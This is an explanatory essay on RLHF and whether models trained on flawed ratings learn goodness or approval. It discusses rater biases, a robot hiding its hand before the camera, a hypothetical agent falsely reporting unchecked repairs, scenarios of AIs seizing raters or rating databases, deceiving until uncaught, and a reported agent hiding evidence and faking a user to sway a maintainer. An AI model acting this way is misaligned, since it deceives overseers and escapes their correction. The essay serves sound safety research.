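# Whether a model trained on flawed human ratings can learn what is actually good

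## How human ratings train a model, and what a systematic mistake is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Raters say which outputs they prefer, and the training then makes similar outputs more likely. Researchers turned to it for goals that are easy to recognise but hard to write down as a formula, such as a helpful answer or a backflip. It became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022. RLHF is now one of several stages in training language models. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) lists it beside imitation of chosen examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable answer, such as mathematics. He also notes that AI models now supply part of the feedback that once came only from people. Here, "grader" means any person, model or program that assigns the training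 score.

Raters look at what the system shows them and express approval through a score, a ranking or a thumbs-up. Developers want the system to learn what is good, meaning what the raters would want if they knew all the relevant facts and made no mistakes. Approval and goodness mostly match, but people also approve of some bad things, often in predictable ways. Researchers disagree about what a system trained on approval ends up pursuing. Some expect it to pursue good results, because most of what people approve of is good. Others expect it to pursue approval itself and, once it is capable enough, to control what its observers see. Still others think ratings alone cannot determine what is good, so learning it requires information from another source.

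### From comparisons to a policy

The modern method comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues. Raters watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and chose the better clip. A neural network, the reward model, learned from their choices to score clips. A second network, the policy, chose the movements and learned by trial and error to get high scores. Raters then compared clips of its new behaviour, and the cycle repeated. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a rater's time. Meanwhile, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated practice, and the reward model scored all of it in the rater's place.

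A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, links the comparisons to the scores. If outputs A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A and B have equal scores, the formula predicts that raters will pick each one half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, it predicts that they will pick A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the predicted percentages to the recorded choices, by minimizing the average of $-\ln P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change them. A reward model of this kind therefore has no fixed score for "good enough", and, as Lambert points out, the answer a rater picks may just be the less incorrect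 of two incorrect ones.

With a language model, written answers to a prompt take the place of the clips, and the policy is the language model itself. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the policy's answer, and the first term is the average score. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities for different answers have drifted from that model's, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the starting model to raise its score. Developers add the penalty to guard against overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls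 or gets worse.

### Mistakes that average out and mistakes that do not

Raters often disagree with their own earlier judgments. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports an experiment in which ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. The sample is small, but it gives a rough idea of how noisy a single rating is.

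Christiano and colleagues allowed for slips of this sort by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. These random answers do limited harm. Suppose 80% of attentive raters would choose a right answer over a wrong one. If one response in ten is random, that share drops to 77%, and the fitted gap in scores drops from ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, to ln(0.77/0.23), about 1.21. The right answer still scores higher, and the chance of getting the order wrong approaches zero as more ratings are collected. Neural networks also often tolerate a good deal of random noise in their labels.

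A systematic error is a mistake that raters make predictably in a certain kind of case. For example, if 70% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the wrong answer's fitted score will be higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The standard error of that estimate is about 0.22 with 100 raters and about 0.02 with 10,000, so adding raters makes the estimate more precise without correcting the mistake.

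Training the policy can then enlarge the error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) analyzes an ideally trained policy, for which a change of $\Delta$ in the score gap multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. With the gap of 0.85, the odds of the confident wrong answer over the right one become 2.3 times what they were in the starting model at $\beta = 1$, and nearly 5,000 times at $\beta = 0.1$.

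Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk distinguish correlation between raters' judgements from a lean that all the raters share. They suggest that long, distressing annotation work might shift people's judgements in a common direction. No measurements yet support this hypothesis, but the arithmetic applies to any common lean. Correlation makes the estimate less precise. A thousand raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, carry about as much information as 48 independent raters. A common lean biases the estimate even if every rater judges independently, and adding raters does not reduce it. A shift from 50% to 53% in favour of one answer leaves a score gap of 0.12, however many people take part.

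Researchers have measured some of these systematic mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed language models to write either assertively or hesitantly and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. They then carefully marked a subset of the outputs themselves. The crowdworkers reported factual errors less often than the researchers did, by about 5 percentage points on hesitant text and about 22 on assertive text. (The researchers were testing their own hypothesis, so their markings are not a perfectly neutral standard.) Assertive text also got higher ratings for overall quality. Studies cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) find that preference data also favour longer answers and answers that match what the user already believes. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky considers regular, describable errors like these lethal in a powerful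 enough system.

### The hand in front of the camera

The clearest example of looking good without being good comes from the same 2017 work. OpenAI trained a simulated robot to grasp an object, and raters judged its attempts from video. The policy learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp on screen. Trial and error had turned up a movement that scored well, and training reinforced it, which explains the behavior without assuming any plan to deceive. The researchers addressed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

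Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use such a case to show what happens when raters see only part of the situation. Because the picture is a two-dimensional view of a three-dimensional scene, a real grasp and a hand that merely blocks the view can look identical. They then get the same rating, however closely the rater looks. The white lines worked because they added the missing information about depth, but someone first had to notice that it was missing.

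### Representing goodness and pursuing it

Whether the reward model can represent goodness is a separate question from whether the policy ends up pursuing it, though arguments about flawed ratings often conflate the two.

In the robot case, a reward model that takes in only the camera picture must give the same score to a real grasp and to a fake that looks the same, whatever the raters say. With a second camera, and raters who can see both views, it might be able to represent the difference.

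Different aims can produce the same well-scored behaviour, so a policy's aims can't be inferred from its scores alone. Even a perfect reward model could train a policy that cares only about the score and behaves well only as long as good behaviour earns it. Choosing actions by what one believes the grader will reward, whatever the users or developers want, is called reward-seeking. But a language model has also read a great deal about honesty and good workmanship before any rater sees its answers, and it might act on those ideas even where the reward model is somewhat wrong. Much of the hope for training on approval depends on this second possibility.

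The researchers John Wentworth and Eli Tyre make a similar distinction in a written dialogue, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, but theirs is between the concepts an AI has and the goals it plans towards. Tyre imagines giving a powerful AI a trillion examples of happy situations, such as picnics, camping trips and a book on a rainy day, and asks whether it would learn a usable concept of happiness. Wentworth thinks it would form a concept much like the human one, and would hardly need the labels to do so, but he guesses that it would plan towards high ratings rather than happiness. Showing that a model understands what people want therefore doesn't show that it will pursue it.

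### What counts as good

A working definition of goodness is what raters would want if they were fully informed and made no mistakes. Its weakness is that it assumes these raters would all want the same thing.

Happiness is a good test because it looks like a simple target. In *What to Do on Spring Break?*, Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003) asked 41 students how much they expected to enjoy their spring holiday, prompted them seven times a day during it to record how they felt, and asked again afterwards. The students predicted and remembered both a better holiday and more unpleasant feelings than they had reported during it. People can also remember an experience as less enjoyable than they reported at the time. In *Memorable meals*, people's happiness with what they ate averaged 80.4 at the time of eating, 75.4 when they looked back just after the study, and 79.3 four weeks later.

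It is unclear which of these figures is the mistake. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) argue in *Back to Bentham?* that systematic errors in how people remember experiences can lead them to prefer an option that was worse to live through. Yet the students' memories of the holiday predicted whether they wanted to go again, and the feelings they had recorded at the time added nothing to the prediction. Wirtz and colleagues also describe an older experiment with icy water. People were more willing to repeat the trial they remembered as less painful than the one they had rated as less painful at the time, even after the researchers explained the difference.

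Wentworth infers from the disagreement among measures that "happiness" may refer to several separate things, so an AI that delivers one of them may not give people what they want. Tyre replies that the measures overlap, and that enough examples might capture every aspect people care about even if the concept stays vague. The holiday study partly supports this reply, because feelings at the time and later memories were closely related even though their levels differed. The ambiguity would matter most if a system greatly increased one measure at the expense of the others. It matters much less in cases like the robot hand, where any sensible standard would count an empty hand as a failure.

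### An agent that repairs software

In a hypothetical example, an AI agent repairs software faults and reports back to a rater, who rates each repair from 0 to 1. For simplicity, the training uses that rating directly as the score. On 90% of tasks, the rater can run the software and check the result. On the other 10%, the rater sees only the agent's report, and half of those repairs have failed.

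| Situation | Share of all tasks | What the agent reports | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater can check | 90% | Anything | Follows the actual result |
| Rater sees only the report; repair worked | 5% | Success, truthfully | 0.9 |
| Rater sees only the report; repair failed | 5% | Failure, honestly | 0.3 |
| The same failed repairs | the same 5% | Success, falsely | 0.9 |

True and false reports of success both get 0.9 because the rater reads the same words. An honest report of failure gets 0.3 because the rater is disappointed that the fault is still there. If the rater knew the facts, the honest report of failure would get a higher rating than the false report of success, because it lets someone fix the software instead of leaving it broken with nobody looking. The mistake is systematic because it occurs on a recognisable kind of task and each new rater repeats it. An agent that always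 reports honestly and an agent that claims success whenever nobody can check behave identically on 95% of tasks. On each of the remaining 5%, the dishonest agent gets a rating 0.6 higher.

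## The argument that training will favour high ratings over good results

The software-repair agent gets 0.6 more for falsely reporting success than for honestly reporting failure, on the few tasks its rater cannot check. Pessimists about training on approval think that many such advantages together produce an AI that aims at high ratings, and that a powerful AI of that kind would take control of whatever produces the ratings. Yudkowsky gave the best-known short version of this argument in 2022, as item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. *AGI Ruin* lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, will kill everyone.

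### Item 20

One of the two claims in item 20 is that a learner that predicts raters' answers well will also predict their mistakes, because the mistakes are regular. It will therefore learn what Yudkowsky calls "an unfaithful description of human preferences". In the earlier case, 70% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. A reward model that predicts this 70% has an average loss of 0.61 per comparison. A reward model that favours the right answer, predicting that 70% of raters will choose it, has a loss of 0.95. Training lowers the loss, so it moves the model towards the raters' mistake, and a more capable model would only reproduce that mistake more exactly. Yudkowsky calls the problem a fact about "the territory, not the map" because it lies in the ratings, whatever learner one uses.

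The other claim is that a system that perfectly maximised the rewards people assign would kill them. Yudkowsky means this literally. He writes that he would settle for a powerful AI that did one large engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He gives two reasons for the claim. A system can get high reward by doing what people want, or by deceiving, corrupting or replacing the people who assign the reward (item 18). And nobody knows a test that a webcam's picture would pass only if the people outside the frame were safe (item 19). The robot hand in front of the camera was a harmless example of the same problem.

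Item 20, though, covers only what follows if a system pushes hard for high ratings, and leaves open whether training produces such a system. Wentworth points out in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* that it is compatible with a much better outcome, in which people train an AI on labelled examples of happy and unhappy humans, ask it for more happy humans, and get them. Yudkowsky doesn't expect that to work, but for reasons separate from item 20.

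It also isn't obvious why ratings that are a little off, in a predictable direction, should be fatal. Wentworth agrees that they wouldn't be, provided they are only a little off everywhere. A short calculation bears this out. Write $A$ for approval and $G$ for goodness, and suppose the two never differ by more than $C$. If $a$ is the option with the highest approval and $g$ is the best option, then

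$$G(a) \;\ge\; A(a) - C \;\ge\; A(g) - C \;\ge\; G(g) - 2C$$

The highest-rated option is therefore at most $2C$ worse than the best one. If ratings run from 0 to 1 and are never off by more than 0.05, the loss is at most 0.1, however hard the system searches. Wentworth claims that human ratings are far less accurate than this, and that in many kinds of situation they are "spectacularly far off" from what people want. Developers would struggle to fix this by collecting more ratings in those situations. As Yudkowsky argues in item 10, they can't let a system take lethal actions and then give those actions low ratings. They have to train it where its failures are survivable and hope that what it learns carries over to situations where they aren't.

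### Wentworth's four steps

In the dialogue Wentworth describes how an AI might come to push for ratings in the first place. Set out as steps, the argument is this:

1. The system forms a concept of human happiness, or of whatever else the developers meant the ratings to track. It also forms a concept of the process that produces the ratings.
2. Training leads the system to plan towards one of its own concepts.
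3. Wherever happiness and ratings come apart during training, planning towards high ratings earns more reward. So high ratings become the target.
4. After training, the system goes on planning towards high ratings, with more power and more options than before. The most reliable way to get them is now to control what the observers see, or to control the observers.

The argument depends on Wentworth's distinction between the concepts an AI has and the goals it plans towards. He compares an AI's concept to something a computer program can point at. The AI can use its concept of happiness to learn new facts about happiness, predict what people will do, or understand the word when somebody types it. Happiness becomes a goal only if some planning process takes the concept as its target and drives the AI's actions.

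Tyre took this to be the familiar distinction between outer and inner alignment, but Wentworth said it was a different one. Outer alignment concerns whether the feedback signal, which is outside the AI, is highest when people get what they want. Inner alignment concerns whether the trained AI actually pursues what they want. Wentworth's distinction is between two things inside the AI, a concept it reasons with and a concept it plans towards. He added that if one insisted on the usual terms, his worry would be closer to the opposite of an inner alignment failure, because the AI closely follows faulty feedback. Two things have to happen before that feedback leads to harm, though. Training first attaches the AI's planning to one of its own concepts, and planning towards that concept then leads to different results when circumstances change.

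### Forming the concepts

Wentworth bases his confidence that an AI will form a human-like concept of happiness on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different minds will arrive at many of the same concepts because those concepts are useful for describing the world. He is less sure that happiness in particular is natural enough to qualify, since different measures of it agree poorly.

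There is now some evidence from working systems for the other half of step 1, that a model has a concept of the rating process. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a November 2026 lecture in which Christiano said that AI systems can notice when people are testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for. A system that does this has a usable concept of its evaluator, but that alone doesn't show what the system is trying to achieve with the concept, which is Wentworth's own point about concepts.

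### From a concept to a target

Step 2 is an assumption, as Wentworth acknowledges. He pictures an AI as having a model of the world, a concept that serves as its goal, and a search for plans that satisfy that concept. A system could instead run on a large collection of habits and urges, none of which represents a goal. Wentworth sets this possibility aside based on what he calls a rough claim, that an AI is *general* to about the extent that it works by modelling and planning, because urges only cover the situations that formed them.

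He also says that the outcome depends on how the most powerful systems come about. If an AI passes some critical level of ability during training, training will probably continue for a while, giving planning time to displace the urges. But an existing model might instead pass that level because people find a better way to prompt and connect it. The result could be more like a human being, whom he describes as a big jumble of instinct and general-purpose search. Tyre doubted that GPT-4, the leading model when they talked, worked by planning towards a concept at all.

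Step 3 seems to follow almost by arithmetic. In the software example, an agent that lies whenever nobody can check gains 0.6 on 5% of its tasks, or 0.03 per task on average. The gain is small, but nothing on the other tasks offsets it. Catching some of the lies doesn't necessarily reverse the advantage. Suppose the rater starts to audit a random share $p$ of the reports and gives a 0 to every false claim it catches. A false claim then averages $0.9(1-p)$ and an honest admission still gets 0.3, so lying is rated higher on average as long as $p$ is below two thirds. If the rater catches half the lies, for example, a false claim still averages 0.45.

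Tyre described a related mechanism at the start of the dialogue. Raters mark down the misrepresentations they notice and reward the ones they miss, so over many rounds training turns accidental misrepresentation into skilled deception. Collecting all the ratings in advance doesn't obviously help, because the policy can learn to exploit the reward model just as it would have exploited the rater. Wentworth agrees that this problem is also lethal but thinks it is "not quite the same" as item 20, because it arises from the interaction between policy and rater, whereas item 20 would hold even for a learner that never influenced its raters.

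The arithmetic doesn't show which aim the extra reward selects. The false reports could come from an agent that plans towards high ratings, one that wants working software but has picked up a habit of claiming success when nobody can check, or one that is sincerely overconfident about repairs it can't test. All three would get the same score on every task. Yudkowsky concedes in item 17 that, in general, developers can shape behaviour they observe but have no systematic way to put a particular aim into a system or verify that it is there.

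Wentworth's case for the ratings-planner therefore rests on generalisation. In Tyre's summary, which Wentworth accepted, intelligence consists largely in finding the true explanation of one's observations, and the true explanation of all the rewards and penalties is "this particular training process right here". A habit would be enough to handle a single quirk in the ratings, but there are thousands of unrelated quirks, from a taste for confident prose to a dislike of bad news, and the aim of getting high ratings covers them all, including those the system hasn't met yet. This seems to be the strongest argument for step 3, but it assumes that the system's motives generalise as well as its beliefs do. If they don't, pessimists have a different reason to worry, because a patchwork of narrow habits would leave the system with no habit against many dangerous actions.

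Existing models provide only weak evidence about this argument. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who posts as evhub, judged most current language models "pretty well aligned", though he remains very worried about future systems. He would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection over what a median human would want. If training on flawed ratings reliably made models crudely seek approval, one might expect to see more of this in existing models, so Hubinger's judgement counts somewhat against the argument. It is not strong evidence, because a model that plans for high ratings would also behave well wherever raters reward good behaviour and it has no way to influence them.

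Perfect raters would remove the pressure in step 3, but they would not determine which target the AI learns. Tyre asked whether the problem would vanish if the raters were omniscient, and Wentworth answered "roughly speaking, yes". On this account, happy humans and ratings that indicate happy humans would go together in every training case, so training would not reward either target more than the other. The two would still diverge later, when the AI could interfere with the ratings. Which one it had learned to pursue would depend on other things, such as which was simpler for it to represent.

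### Three endings

Wentworth gives three versions of step 4, depending on what exactly the AI's concept of the rating process turns out to be.

In one case, the concept is a hypothetical person who looks at a few snapshots of the world, taken at certain places and times, and gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The AI then puts great effort into controlling what a camera at those places and times would record, and uses the rest of the universe for whatever helps. In another, the concept refers to the actual raters in their building, and the AI locks them into mechanical suits that make their fingers press the thumbs-up button for ever. In the third, which he describes as luckier, the concept refers to the place in the software where the ratings are stored, so the AI takes over the software and fills the database with thumbs-up. It might then stop, or it might go on to cover the universe with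 such databases.

These stories assume a very powerful system, as Wentworth acknowledges. He argues for the target separately and is asking here what a strong system would do with it. Step 3 favours ratings over happiness because the two sometimes differ during training. But the snapshot, the rater's finger and the database entry always occur together in ordinary training, since each thumbs-up involves all three. So the reasoning that rules out happiness does not show which of these targets training would favour, or what else might fit the same record. Wentworth's claim requires only that most of the candidates end badly for people. That is plausible for the three he lists, though least certain for the database.

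### Why punishing such acts in simulation need not help

A natural reply is that any sensible developer would train the AI not to behave this way. Tyre expected developers to put the AI in a simulated world, let it try to lock simulated people into suits, and give it a very low score when it did.

Wentworth answers that the AI learns from the score to choose whatever it expects to be rated highly. By assumption, it has an accurate model of how people train it, including the simulation. When it gets the chance to capture the simulated people, it predicts that the real raters, who are watching, would give a low rating. It therefore holds back, and training reinforces this reasoning. Outside the simulation, it applies the same reasoning to the people who really produce the ratings and concludes that capturing them would lead to excellent ratings. It then has no reason to hold back, because its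 only reason was the real raters' disapproval, which it can now prevent them from expressing.

Wentworth's argument holds even if the system is entirely myopic, meaning that it cares only about its score for the current episode. Discussions of AI risk often feature a system that behaves well during training in order to reach the outside world with its goals intact. Wentworth's system needn't be thinking about release or deceiving anybody. The argument is harder to dismiss without this assumption, which is one of the more demanding ones.

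The argument also assumes that the AI will recognise when the real raters come within reach and will extend its reasoning correctly to a situation it has never practised. Repeated punishment must leave no lasting aversion to harming people, which Tyre found hard to believe. The target must also still motivate the AI after training ends. Nobody assigns a score on most jobs after release, so a system that cares about an actual recorded rating for the present episode has little to gain from seizing anything, unless it can arrange for somebody to rate it. The worry is stronger if training continues while the system is in use, or if, as in the snapshot story, the target is what a rater *would* say.

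Marking down particular acts has a further weakness, which Tyre raised against his own position. A system that still aims for high ratings will turn to the nearest method that training didn't penalise. Developers can forbid the suits, but they must also anticipate bribes, threats and doctored video.

### Yudkowsky's alien target

Yudkowsky agrees that the outcome is deadly but disagrees with Wentworth about how it happens. In item 16 he argues that even very hard training on an exact measure doesn't create an AI that pursues that measure. His example is evolution, which selected humans only for passing on their genes and produced creatures who use contraception. In item 33 he says that an AI's thoughts are not built from human concepts and are "utterly alien on a staggering scale". On Wentworth's reading, then, Yudkowsky would deny that the AI forms a human-like concept of happiness, and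 would expect it to aim at neither happiness nor ratings.

Yudkowsky doesn't expect anyone to build a faithful maximiser of ratings, so item 20 is a fallback argument. Even if someone solved item 16 by finding a method that makes an AI pursue exactly what its trainers reward, Yudkowsky argues in item 20 that the result would still be fatal.

Item 21 gives his reason for thinking that an AI will end up with accurate beliefs but the wrong goals. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions. An odd goal that happens to produce well-scored behaviour in every training case causes no such failures, so nothing corrects it. Wentworth could accept most of this. But when a goal and high ratings call for different behaviour during training, the scoring pushes the system towards high ratings. The two accounts differ on how often that happens and how precisely it shapes the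 system's goals. Evolution is weak evidence here because it is a single case and, as Wentworth grants, AI training differs from it in several important ways.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, keeps to the alien version, in which training yields strange drives that merely happen to go with good scores. In an anniversary post under the same title, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recount a summer in which AI agents escaped their developers' control, coordinated to cheat on tasks and hacked other companies. One would expect cheating both from a system that aims at its score and from one whose strange drives formed while cheating was rewarded, so these incidents can't be used to decide between Wentworth's account and Yudkowsky's.

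Yudkowsky has since complicated the distinction between understanding and aiming. In *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)* (2026), he argues that the part of a current AI that converses, apologises and seems to want to obey does not control the part that writes the code. He compares the talking part to Schulenburg, the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who sincerely wanted peace and learned of the invasion only hours before it began. Yudkowsky bases his argument on one incident and his own observation of two models from August 2026, so it is more a hypothesis than a finding. If he is right, a model's sincere account of its own good intentions would be poor evidence of what its actions aim at.

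### Playing the training game

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), the researcher Ajeya Cotra reached a similar conclusion by considering how companies would probably build such a system. In the most straightforward plan, which she calls "human feedback on diverse tasks", a company trains one large neural network on many difficult jobs at once, such as software development, novel-writing and forecasting, and people's judgements supply much of the reward. She assumes that companies are racing one another and take only the obvious safety measures.

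Cotra argues that by the time such a system can do advanced research, it will also understand how its developers train it and what its raters believe and like. It can then "play the training game", which means working out what will score highest and doing that, while looking as helpful and honest as the raters want. A system playing the game keeps the reward that an honest system loses whenever the truth is unwelcome or the rater is mistaken. If raters penalise the deception they catch, the system may learn honesty, but it may equally learn to deceive only when it will get away with it, and developers can't tell from the scores which it has learned. Cotra thinks the penalties will probably select for patience, favouring systems that wait to deceive until they won't be caught.

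While people control the training, a system that acts to get high ratings looks well behaved. This becomes dangerous once many copies of the system are doing research and running businesses faster than anyone can follow, because seizing control may then serve the system better than continuing to please people.

Unlike Wentworth, Cotra doesn't need to say what the system ultimately wants. If it wants reward, it has a motive to take over the source of the reward. If it wants something else, perhaps one of Yudkowsky's alien goals, it still has a motive to score well for now, because a low score would lead training to change it. Her conclusion therefore depends less on step 3. But she has to assume that a system with other goals cares about what happens after training and plans for it, an assumption Wentworth's version avoids. Her conclusion is also explicitly limited to what happens without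 specific countermeasures, so it wouldn't apply to a company that found good ones.

### Christiano's warning

In 2022 Cotra wrote that AI of this kind could plausibly arrive in the next 15 to 30 years. Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and long expected AI to advance gradually enough for people to make it safe, now talks about the next one to three years. In September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

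He expanded on this in Toronto on 9 November, in the first of his three Hinton Lectures, which the organisers list as *AI alignment* (AI Safety Foundation, 2026). He opened by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

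Christiano and his host, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, gave a reason close to the one in the dialogue. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that they called RLHF a temporary band-aid because it gives an AI an incentive to score highly rather than to help people. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that the UK AI Security Institute was testing earlier in the year. To complete a challenge, the agent posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub. When a human maintainer stood in the way, it hid the evidence and created a fake user to argue that the request was reasonable. This is striking evidence that a current system will manipulate an observer who obstructs it. It is weaker evidence for step 3, because an agent that cared only about completing the challenge, and not about a score, would have had the same reason to lie.

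Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of takeover over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, and that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence by then if nobody slowed down. These estimates reflect his views on how fast AI is advancing and how poorly laboratories guard their models, as well as on what training does to an AI's aims. Yudkowsky is even more pessimistic about the technical problem. In an August 2026 debate with Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, he said he expected that current human institutions could not align a superintelligence. gustaf (2026) records in *Transcript* that Irving signalled strong disagreement.

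Christiano's position on ratings is less absolute than item 20. He expects that improving graders and fixing the flaws that models exploit will keep helping for the next few generations of models. Beyond that, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and he hopes AI systems will themselves find a better method as they become that capable.

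## The argument that some real goodness is learned and restrains the system

Wentworth's argument concludes with an AI that plans to get high ratings and cares about nothing else. Tyre, who questioned him throughout *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, accepted much of the argument but doubted this conclusion. Raters reward good work as well as work that only looks good, so he expected training to leave the AI with some care for what is actually good. The AI could be imperfect, as long as its care for people outweighed whatever it could gain by seizing its raters or their cameras.

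### A mixture of motives

In the software example, 90% of the ratings are based on the actual result of the repair. An agent that had learned only to write convincing reports would fail on all those tasks, so training has to build some tendency to make software work. If that tendency becomes a motive as well as a skill, it gives the agent a reason to reject plans that sacrifice the software, or its users, for ratings.

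A little of this motive might go a long way. Suppose an AI gives weight $w$ to goodness and $1-w$ to approval, and a takeover would raise approval by $a$ and lower goodness by $L$. The AI refuses to take over if

$$wL > (1-w)\,a, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad w > \frac{a}{a+L}$$

If the AI cares about its average rating, which is already 0.9 out of 1, a takeover can raise it by at most 0.1. If the harm from the takeover counts as a loss of 10 on the same scale, a 1% weight on goodness is enough to outweigh that gain. But if the AI cares about the total number of thumbs-up, and a takeover would let it add a million of them, goodness would need more than 99.99% of the weight. So Tyre's hope depends on how the AI adds up approval as well as on whether its motives are mixed.

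Wentworth's third step, which Tyre restated in terms of evidence, challenges this argument. Every score fits the hypothesis "do what the raters like" at least as well as it fits a plain lesson such as "don't hurt people", so after enough training the plain lesson might have no influence left. Small advantages compound quickly. If 50 ratings in 1,000 each favour "do what the raters like" by a factor of 1.1, and the rest are neutral, the odds shift towards it by a factor of $1.1^{50}$, or about 117.

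Training a neural network differs somewhat from weighing hypotheses, because it puts pressure on a motive only where that motive lowers the score. An agent that cares about working software, but habitually claims success when nobody can check, already gets the highest available rating on every task. Further training therefore puts little pressure on that care, unless the network can represent one general aim more simply than an aim with a long list of exceptions. The pressure Wentworth describes gives good grounds to expect dishonesty about unchecked repairs, but weaker grounds to expect the agent's other good motives to disappear.

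### Values that form before the AI understands its raters

Tyre also thought that the order of learning matters. Early in training, an AI has no clear picture of the people who rate it. It learns that particular things are good or bad and makes patchy attempts to find a principle behind them. "Don't hurt the humans" is a much easier principle to learn than a detailed theory of the rating process, so the AI might learn it first. It would then already care about not hurting people by the time it worked out where its ratings came from.

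An AI that cares about people would also not want training to remove that care, because an agent judges any proposed change to its values by the values it has now. Tyre admitted that following this idea seemed to have led him to "a bizarre scenario". The AI would predict its raters' mistakes and go along with them, which would leave training nothing to correct. After release it would stop pretending and do what it had wanted all along, some combination of hacking the ratings and not hurting anyone.

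Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, makes a similar argument, using bananas as an example. If an AI comes to value bananas early and still values them halfway through training, it will steer the rest of its training to keep that value, because losing it would mean fewer bananas. Turner considers the argument reasonably strong but not airtight, and thinks the main difficulty is instilling the right value early. The same mechanism would protect a bad value equally well. An AI that had learned early to flatter people would try to keep doing so, and if it protected this habit by behaving as its trainers wanted, they would struggle to tell it from an AI with good values.

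Wentworth would class an early aversion to hurting people as an urge, and he expects long training to replace urges with planning. Tyre partly agreed. He suggested that people really care about their friends, instead of constantly calculating their own advantage, partly because the calculation takes too much effort and other people can catch them doing it. An AI with far more computing power would have less use for such shortcuts. But he also gave the human drive for status as an example of a value that survived a huge change of circumstances. Natural selection produced that drive in small ancestral groups, and it now guides people through careers that nobody in those groups could have imagined. He added that he might be choosing the example because it happened to work out.

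Language models raise a more direct problem for the early-values argument. They learn about raters, rewards and AI training from text before anyone rates them, so there may be no period when they learn values without having learned about ratings. Developers could try to teach values first by rating a model much earlier, but its outputs at that stage are mostly gibberish, so raters couldn't tell which of two outputs shows better values.

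### Enclosing a region of acceptable values

Tyre didn't think an AI needed an exact definition of happiness. He pictured possible values as a space with many dimensions, in which a large region would be acceptable to people. "We're trying to bound a volume," he said, and a trillion examples might bound it on every side that matters.

Tyre tested the idea on futures that an AI had optimised very hard. He thought it would be fine if the AI decided that happy people might as well be emulations (minds running on computers), because they would still be having fun. He would be horrified if it instead produced beings that went through the motions of having fun without experiencing it. So the examples would have to establish that people must be conscious, but could leave open what kind of bodies they have, if any.

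Wentworth replied with a story about Alice, who says she wants a flurgle but isn't sure whether that is a chair, a petunia, a volcano or a blue whale. Bob hands her a petunia. Alice's uncertainty doesn't mean that any of the four would satisfy her, and the same is true of the several meanings of happiness. Tyre answered that training gives an AI far more than one undefined word, and that it is closer to a million rounds of twenty questions.

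Twenty yes-or-no answers can separate about a million possibilities ($2^{20}$), so the amount of information probably isn't the obstacle. But Alice has to know the answers, and the questions have to test the distinction in doubt. Every happy person in Tyre's trillion examples is conscious, so the labels fit "conscious people having fun" and "bodies that look as if they are having fun" equally well. Another trillion examples of the same kind wouldn't separate the two. Including some unconscious partygoers might help if raters labeled them correctly, but a rater watching a film of the party would give them a thumbs-up. This systematic error would put the learned boundary in the wrong place.

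Wentworth's deeper doubt is still whether training on ratings would make an AI pursue a concept of happiness at all. If it did, he told Tyre, even optimizing hard for a "pretty good" concept might turn out all right.

### What reward does to a network

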